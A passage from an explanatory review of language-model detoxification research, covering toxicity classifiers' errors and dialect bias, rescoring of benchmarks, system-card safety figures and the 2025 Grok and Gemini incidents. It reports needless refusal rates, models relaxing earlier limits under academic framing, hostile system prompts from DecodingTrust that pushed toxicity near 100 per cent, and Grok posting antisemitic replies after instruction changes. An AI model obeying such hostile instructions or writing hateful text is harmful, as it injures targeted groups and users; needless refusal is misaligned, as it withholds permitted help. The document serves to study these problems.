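| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
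|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Output filter and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

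Of the methods used alone, the output filter did best. Assuming every prompt was equally risky, it removed 91 per cent of toxic continuations on non-toxic prompts and 81 per cent on toxic ones. This fits the earlier reasoning that choosing among samples should work well against toxicity. On the same assumption, PPLM removed half of the toxic continuations on non-toxic prompts. This is further evidence that PPLM depends heavily on its settings, since its results had already differed widely between the 2020 and 2021 tests.

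With the strictest training filter, the model had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, although it had never trained on a document that scored above 0.05. Either the model could produce toxic text from mild training material, or some of the text that Perspective flagged wasn't toxic.

### What the raters found

Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators read 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three rating each continuation. The annotators judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and stopped at the end of a sentence, because the usual cut-off at 20 tokens can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word.

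The average human toxicity rating for each version's output closely tracked its average Perspective score, and both fell. The methods did reduce toxicity, and ranking them by average Perspective score gave roughly the right order.

Individual high scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic. There is least evidence for the version that combined all three methods, because only three of its rated continuations scored 0.75 or more.

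Many of the false alarms mentioned a minority. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2 per cent of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms, 34 per cent to be toxic and the rest to be unclear, so the word is a poor sign of toxicity.

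The raters also disagreed with one another, for example over satire, quoted insults and rudeness about hateful groups. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human ratings are also expensive to collect, and 62 per cent of the annotators reported at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

### How false alarms distort the comparison

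As toxic text gets rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a classifier's flags, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose 300 of 10,000 continuations are toxic, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It flags 240 toxic continuations and 49 harmless ones, so 17 per cent of its flags are false alarms. If a method removes 95 per cent of the toxic text, 15 toxic continuations remain. The classifier then flags 12 of those and 50 harmless ones, so 81 per cent of its flags are false alarms.

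Flagged continuations have fallen by only 79 per cent, although real toxicity has fallen by 95 per cent. Suppose a sentiment classifier has the same error rates, half of the 10,000 continuations are negative, and steering removes 95 per cent of those. The flags then fall from 4,025 to 249, or by 94 per cent. The same real improvement looks larger for sentiment because negative continuations were more common to begin with.

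With these invented error rates, false alarms alone would make suppressing toxicity look harder than promoting positive sentiment. If the method also steers the model away from harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, the distortion is smaller and the score improves, but the model avoids text it has no need to avoid.

### What the filters cost

The strictest training filter discarded 78 per cent of C4, although only 0.6 per cent of the collection's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. This was a large change, whereas in theory removing such a rare attribute requires only a small change to a model.

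The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model with less than a third as many parameters. Its perplexity rose from 10 to 12 on the least toxic web documents and from 14 to 34 on the most toxic ones. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. Raters still found its continuations almost as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the unmodified model's, so people reading short samples could easily have missed the damage.

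The losses also differed between groups. Welbl and colleagues measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The unmodified model did equally well on sentences about male and female actors, but the filtered models got worse faster on those about women. Among the ethnic categories, the unmodified model best predicted text about Hispanic Americans, and the filters worsened predictions most for that same category.

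Small losses on such tests don't rule out a serious bias. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If ε is 0.01 and a text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, or a 5 per cent rise in perplexity. A filter could therefore make a model write about women up to 100 times less often while hardly affecting perplexity.

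### African American English

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested whether detoxification harms a model's handling of dialect. The researchers applied clean-text training, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter to GPT-2 Medium, then measured perplexity on pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in the English more typical of white Americans. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

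Every method that could be tested this way raised perplexity more on the minority-related tweets. For example, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned identities. Stronger steering widened the gap. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the matching tweets, and at GeDi's strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high.

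Perplexity can exaggerate the harm because it measures how well a model predicts other people's text, not what the model writes. Xu and colleagues therefore also had the models continue the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of unmodified GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but the continuations were less fluent, less on topic and further from the prompt's style when the prompt was in African American English. The workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with the others.

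Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods use. Annotators who don't know the dialect misread it as rude, and abusive comments often target minorities and therefore mention them. A model or classifier trained on these labels associates both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews similar findings, including a study in which annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

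Dialect bias affects the automatic toxicity scores as well as the model. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their most filtered model with tweets, the automatic toxicity probability of its continuations was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. With 100 continuations per dialect, the difference between the human scores is within the margin of error, so the human ratings do not support the gap in the automatic scores.

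Promoting an attribute can have the same side effect. Xu and colleagues point out that sentiment datasets are also biased against some racial groups, so they expect steering a model towards positive text would change which groups it writes about. They didn't test this, but their reasoning suggests that the side effect comes from biased labels rather than from suppression itself.

Newer models still handle African American English poorly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them preferred standard English continuations even after text in the dialect. Detoxification may not be the cause, since the dialect is already rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that it made up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections, and that quality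 and toxicity filters removed it disproportionately.

### The same text, scored again

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. They report 49 per cent fewer toxic prompts, but their published counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent.

Many of the changes corrected obvious errors. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic. Those that changed most contained swear words the older version had missed, often run together with other words. The new scores are probably better, but they aren't comparable with the old ones.

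The update also changed the model rankings on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was only about six months old. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of them, which was enough to move 24 models in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Many models had nearly identical scores, so a small change could move one past a dozen others. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

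Rescoring also changed the results for detoxification methods. UDDIA, a decoding-time method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 per cent, but rescoring the same text gave 23.6 per cent. The UDDIA paper had compared its own fresh scores with scores that Liu and colleagues published for older methods in 2021. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had in its own paper, and clean-text training looked better.

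This adds to the doubts about Quark's lead over DExperts, because Lu and colleagues also compared new results with scores copied from the 2021 paper. An update to the scoring tool in between could have favoured Quark, but nobody has rescored both sets of text to check.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the scores and the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing anything with them. Their audit was possible only because several teams had released their models' outputs.

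### One classifier for filtering and grading

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw researcher Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team built Perspective with conversations between people in mind, and that developers later began using it on generative models. Hartmann and colleagues list several features that made it a poor scientific instrument. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers and didn't announce every update. It scored each text without context and apparently used only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw also set the scale using a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.5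 doesn't mean that an ordinary web sentence has an even chance of being toxic.

The most serious criticism is that researchers used the same classifier to filter training data and to grade the models trained on it, so the results don't reveal the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people. The filter removes those sentences, the model learns to write fewer of them, and the classifier then gives the model a better score. If the classifier misses a politely worded stereotype, the stereotype passes both the filter and the test.

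Several results described earlier have this weakness to some degree. Gehman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used Perspective both to choose clean training text and to grade the results. Quark used it both as a reward and to grade its results, and TIDE searched for text that would pass Perspective's scoring. Hartmann and colleagues also name DExperts as a method trained on Perspective's labels, but its experts learned from comments that people had labelled. Its link to Perspective is looser, through Jigsaw, which develops Perspective and supplied the comments.

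Hartmann and colleagues also credit Perspective with being free and fast, covering 18 languages, and doing better than academic hate-speech classifiers in realistic tests, though it still performed poorly. Jigsaw published an early finding that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, then ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness makes Perspective's faults unusually visible, and that closed competitors could be worse. Their paper is an argument based on a literature review, so it doesn't measure how much circular grading changed any particular result.

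### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. It cites reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no help with moving to another.

After that date, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or check an old score. For example, a researcher with a new method in 2027 won't be able to compare it with the published figure for DExperts. The researcher could instead collect or regenerate the older methods' text and score everything with another classifier.

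Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but not to score a new model's output. The team collected the scores between May and August 2026 and time-stamped each one because there was no version number to record.

Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Some would directly prevent the problems found with Perspective: a fixed version for every release, a clear definition of what the tool measures, published training data and annotation rules, and a ban on using the same tool to label training data and grade the resulting models. The tool should also take account of who is speaking to whom, report its accuracy separately for each language, and give a score that reflects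 how far people agree. The communities most affected should help define toxicity, and several institutions should share the funding so that no single one can shut the tool down. They haven't built or priced such a tool, and they identify funding and privacy as the main obstacles.

### What could replace it

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it doesn't solve the problem of bias. Its advantage is that researchers can keep a copy, so the same text will always get the same score. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a classifier from the company that makes Detoxify, gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as those for standard English.

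Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy, so a researcher can state exactly what counts as toxic. However, two teams with different policies will get different scores. Hartmann and colleagues assess these models by their design and don't report how often the models agree with people. OpenAI's moderation service is free but has a fixed set of categories, and the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw could with Perspective.

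The best evidence of agreement with people is for general-purpose language models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7, and compared the average for each sentence with the ratings of ten recent models and two classifiers. They also tested sentiment, with ten people rating each sentence.

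| Judge | Average error on toxicity | Average error on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten language models | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Perspective | 0.97 | – |
| Detoxify | 1.31 | – |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) notes that Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, and Detoxify has the same limitation. Converting such a score to a seven-point severity scale adds errors that have little to do with how well the classifier recognizes toxicity. The sentences also came from a language model, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones.

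Other evidence still favours language models as judges of toxicity. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for rewriting toxic text in nine languages, found that language models agreed with people at least as well as a purpose-built toxicity classifier did in every language except Chinese.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found, however, that changing only the rating scale could shift a model's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 performed worst, perhaps because the models took zero to mean "neutral". No model was consistently the most accurate, but combining three judges built on different models reduced the average bias by about a third.

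Toxicity was harder to judge than sentiment for both people and models. The human raters' agreement was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment. Toxicity scores in an experiment are therefore noisier than sentiment scores, whether people or models assign them.

Combining judges won't remove a bias they share. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models 20 messages in both standard and African American English. Eighteen of the models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference was 9 percentage points. Törnberg warns that checking a model against a small sample of human labels is unlikely to reveal this bias. A similar bias affects reward models, which developers use to train assistants on human preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found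 that reward models were 4 per cent less accurate on average for African American English text.

Superficial wording can also sway a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of answers without changing anything else, and most of the 11 models they tested as judges tended to rate those answers safer. Using panels of several models reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. This bias could inflate the scores of methods that teach a model to apologize, as CRINGE may have done in the dialogue experiment.

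### Which rankings survive

The best-supported finding is that detoxified models write less toxic text than unmodified ones. Human raters confirmed this for three methods in the 2021 test on C4 (the training filter, the output filter and PPLM), for four methods on GPT-2 Medium, and for Director, the dialogue model with a built-in classifier.

The order of the methods in the C4 test is also fairly reliable, because Welbl and colleagues scored them together and the average human ratings followed nearly the same order. The smallest differences are less reliable, since false alarms could easily account for the gap between toxicity probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02.

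Pozzobon and colleagues' rescoring partly supports Liu and colleagues' 2021 comparison. GPT-2 Large, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts kept almost the same relative positions when a later version of Perspective scored their text, so DExperts' lead over PPLM and GeDi doesn't depend on the 2021 version. It could still depend on quirks that Perspective kept through the updates.

Comparisons between scores from different years are much weaker. UDDIA's position changed after rescoring, and Quark's original lead over DExperts also relies on copied scores. Quark and TIDE had a further advantage because the classifier that guided them also judged the result.

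The full version of DExperts did slightly better at promoting positive sentiment than at suppressing toxicity, but false alarms could explain a gap that small. The difference between using the expert alone and the anti-expert alone was much larger. The anti-expert worked far better against toxicity, while the expert worked better for sentiment. Liu and colleagues scored both models at the same time with the same classifiers, so scoring errors are unlikely to have caused this reversal.

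## What deployed systems show

Modern assistants rarely write toxic text after harmless prompts. In 2023, outside testers measured a toxicity probability of about 1 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020. But much of the improvement depends on the instructions a model receives. In recent reports, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly test how models handle harmful requests, not how often harmless prompts lead to toxic text. Toxic and repetitive text can still reach users, as two public failures at xAI and Google showed in 2025.

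### Toxicity figures in release reports

In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe a Google language model with 1.2 trillion parameters. They had it write 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. As the prompts became more toxic, so did the model's continuations, while human continuations of the same prompts became slightly less toxic.

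Human continuations are a poor standard here because many of the benchmark's mild openings come from sentences that later turned toxic. Du and colleagues take the model's pattern as a sign that large models sometimes follow their prompts too closely, for example by repeating phrases from them. If so, some toxic text is a form of repetition, in which the model copies the prompt's tone or wording.

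Even with mild prompts, at least one of 25 continuations was very likely to be toxic. Du and colleagues add that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for a product. If every prompt were equally risky, that rate would give a toxicity probability of 0.22 over 25 continuations, about what Gehman and colleagues achieved by training GPT-2 on clean text. A model that did well in the early experiments could therefore be too toxic for a product.

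OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and on people's rankings of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares the 175-billion-parameter versions of the two models on 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be safe and respectful, but about equally toxic without that instruction. Human ratings and Perspective scores both showed this pattern.

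When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did. Training had made the model better at following instructions, whether to avoid toxic text or to produce it, but had done little to make polite text the default.

A third version, trained only on the demonstrations, was the least toxic, but raters liked its text least and thought it fit the prompts worst. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate answers. In the smaller experiments, too, some methods got low toxicity scores partly because their text was monotonous or cut short.

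A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave toxicity rates on RealToxicityPrompts of 0.73 per cent for GPT-4 and 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. This 89 per cent reduction falls between the 81 per cent that DExperts achieved with GPT-2 Large and the 95 per cent first reported for Quark. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show which change made it less toxic.

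### What outside testers found

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested both models with the usual 25 continuations per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was about 1 per cent and expected maximum toxicity stayed below 0.13. Gehman and colleagues had measured 50 per cent and 0.52 for the original GPT-3. If every prompt were equally risky, the fall from 50 to 1 per cent would mean toxic continuations had become nearly 70 times rarer.

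The true change is less certain, because the two groups used different versions of Perspective, and updates to Perspective had already changed the order of HELM's rankings. *DecodingTrust* also added a task description before each prompt, while Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the start of a sentence. Still, the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily. The assistants did as well as the best combinations of filters in Welbl and colleagues' test, which also lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.01.

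OpenAI's figure of 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5 is hard to reconcile with this result. If every continuation had that chance of being toxic, 81 per cent of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. Most of the toxic continuations OpenAI counted may have come from toxic prompts, or OpenAI may have tested another version of GPT-3.5 or presented the prompts differently.

Hostile instructions undid most of the improvement. *DecodingTrust* changed the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The hostile versions included lines such as "You do not need to align with human morals". The most effective one raised toxicity probability to almost 100 per cent. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5, probably because it followed the instructions more precisely. This repeats the InstructGPT result in stronger models and fits the laboratory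 finding that preference training does not remove a model's ability to write toxic text.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) also looked at ordinary use. Answers to 2,353 science and engineering questions had an average toxicity of 0.018, and answers to 672 humanities questions averaged 0.031. The highest score in either group was 0.373, below the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5.

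The most toxic answers in that study came from requests such as "Generate an insult using alliteration." Others came from questions about language, such as which word could replace "stupid". A helpful answer to that question has to contain words that a classifier may flag. A high toxicity score for an assistant may therefore mean only that the model did what the user asked.

### What system cards report now

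Developers now publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists tests covering harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias and many other areas. None of the listed tests measures repetition or how often harmless prompts lead to toxic text.

The nearest equivalent is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model's answer doesn't help with the harm. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tests each model through its programming interface (API), both without a system prompt and with the one from its consumer site, claude.ai. It also counts how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

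The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model failed to handle safely, calculated from the published rates, and the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no system prompt | Unsafe answers, claude.ai | Needless refusals, no system prompt | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
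| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On claude.ai, unsafe answers were 60 to 91 per cent rarer, but needless refusals were more common for every model. As with InstructGPT, part of the good behaviour comes from the instructions rather than the weights. The detoxification experiments showed a similar trade-off, in which stronger suppression usually damaged some harmless text, though here the increase in needless refusals was small.

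These figures are weak evidence about toxicity as this literature uses the term. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counted many that discouraged drug use as failures. Such an answer could be entirely polite, and Perspective would probably give it a low toxicity score.

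The card's most relevant evidence on hateful text comes from long conversations about violent extremism. The model was slightly more likely than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, to write in an extremist's voice when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Reviewers also saw it relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation. Both observations are consistent with the theoretical argument that text in the prompt can make a behaviour more likely even after training has made it rare.

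Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, uses the same kind of test. The model's harmless response rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, again mainly because of responses about illegal drugs.

OpenAI takes its main test cases from real use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of difficult conversations, built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and reports how often the new model's responses stay within OpenAI's policies. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

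Choosing cases this way also biases comparisons between models. If two models are equally safe but fail on different requests, a test built from the first model's failures will make the second look better. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a related jailbreak test, where its older models did worse partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

Another of Astra's jailbreak tests still uses worst-case scoring. An automated attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is similar to scoring a model on the worst of 25 continuations, except that the attacker can adjust its strategy as the model answers.

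Older tests had stopped being useful. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that its models were close to perfect on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, and that it planned to stop publishing the results. A toxicity probability of 1 per cent on a completion test also leaves little room to show improvement. That may be why such figures disappeared from these reports, though none of the companies gives it as a reason.

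The replacement scores for hate and harassment are hard to compare over time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI found that requests to translate offensive text had lowered the score, although its rules allow such translation. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one test. By August 2026, every hate score in OpenAI's update on the GPT-5.6 models was 0.965 or higher. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test, since OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards.

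The GPT-5.5 card also describes an estimate of how often the model produces forbidden content on a sample of anonymized conversations resembling real traffic. This comes closer than any benchmark to measuring what users see. But the estimate combines toxicity with other kinds of forbidden content, and outside researchers can't repeat it because only OpenAI has the conversations.

Google's reports moved in a similar direction. The 2024 model card for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download, listed average scores on RealToxicityPrompts. The 2025 card for Gemma 3 described content safety tests and reported improvements, but gave no toxicity score. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google reported automated safety results only as changes from the previous model, so readers could see whether the model had improved but not how often it failed.

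The loss of a shared toxicity score matters most for downloadable models, because users often train them further. Hawkins and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction data could raise toxicity again, so a developer's score at release may not hold for the versions people run.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies to users. It praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR and other news organizations reported. xAI deleted posts and suspended the account's written replies.

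xAI apologized on 12 July and blamed a software update that had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. The company had tested the instructions by removing lines and identified three that caused the behaviour. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

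According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its other values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. The company removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt.

The second line called for matching the toxicity of the given text, which GLaM had done without instruction. The third included an instruction against repetition, which may have contributed to toxicity, although xAI didn't publish separate results for each part of the line.

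The full cause is somewhat uncertain. Two days before the posts, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The company removed this line after the posts appeared, but its later explanation focused on the old code.

xAI stressed that the update was separate from the underlying language model. The immediate failure was therefore one of instructions, and decoding had no apparent part in it. Training still set the conditions. Nothing in the three lines asks for praise of Hitler, so the model must have been able to write such posts already, and its training didn't hold under fairly mild pressure. Running the same instructions and threads through other companies' models would show how unusual this weakness was, but xAI's account includes no such test.

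### Gemini's self-critical loops

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted answers that had turned into long passages of self-criticism, often after the model had failed to fix a programming error. In one, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species, then repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on X in August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on it. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 per cent of Gemini's traffic and that Google had already released updates to address it. Google did not explain what caused the bug or what the updates changed.

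The examples look like the loops researchers have produced in the laboratory. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models loop more on hard problems, and Xu and colleagues found that each copy of a sentence makes the next more likely. A program the model can't repair is a hard problem, and apologizing after every failed attempt would produce the first few copies. The self-critical wording may come from programmers' complaints in the training data, though that is a guess.

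If this account is right, training made the loop likely and decoding failed to break it. Google's word "bug" doesn't confirm this account, because it could equally refer to a fault in the decoding software or in the way Gemini fed its earlier attempts back into the conversation. Unlike xAI, Google did not name an instruction as the trigger.

### Why incidents don't give rates

Both cases show that these failures occur in widely used products. The Grok case also identifies a trigger, because xAI removed individual lines and observed the effect. Neither case gives a usable failure rate, because people share the strangest answers and ignore millions of ordinary ones. A chatbot that wrote toxic text once in a million replies would still produce 100 toxic replies a day if it sent 100 million, enough for a public scandal. Google's "less than 1 per cent" is only an upper limit, so the actual rate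 could be one conversation in 101 or one in a million.

The incidents also don't show which methods best prevent such failures. An output filter would probably have caught open praise of Hitler, and a repetition penalty might have broken the loop in Gemini's answers. But outsiders don't know which safeguards were already running, and each company changed its system without publishing a comparison of possible fixes. The experiments on small models are still better evidence of which methods work, even though those models are much weaker than the ones that failed in public.
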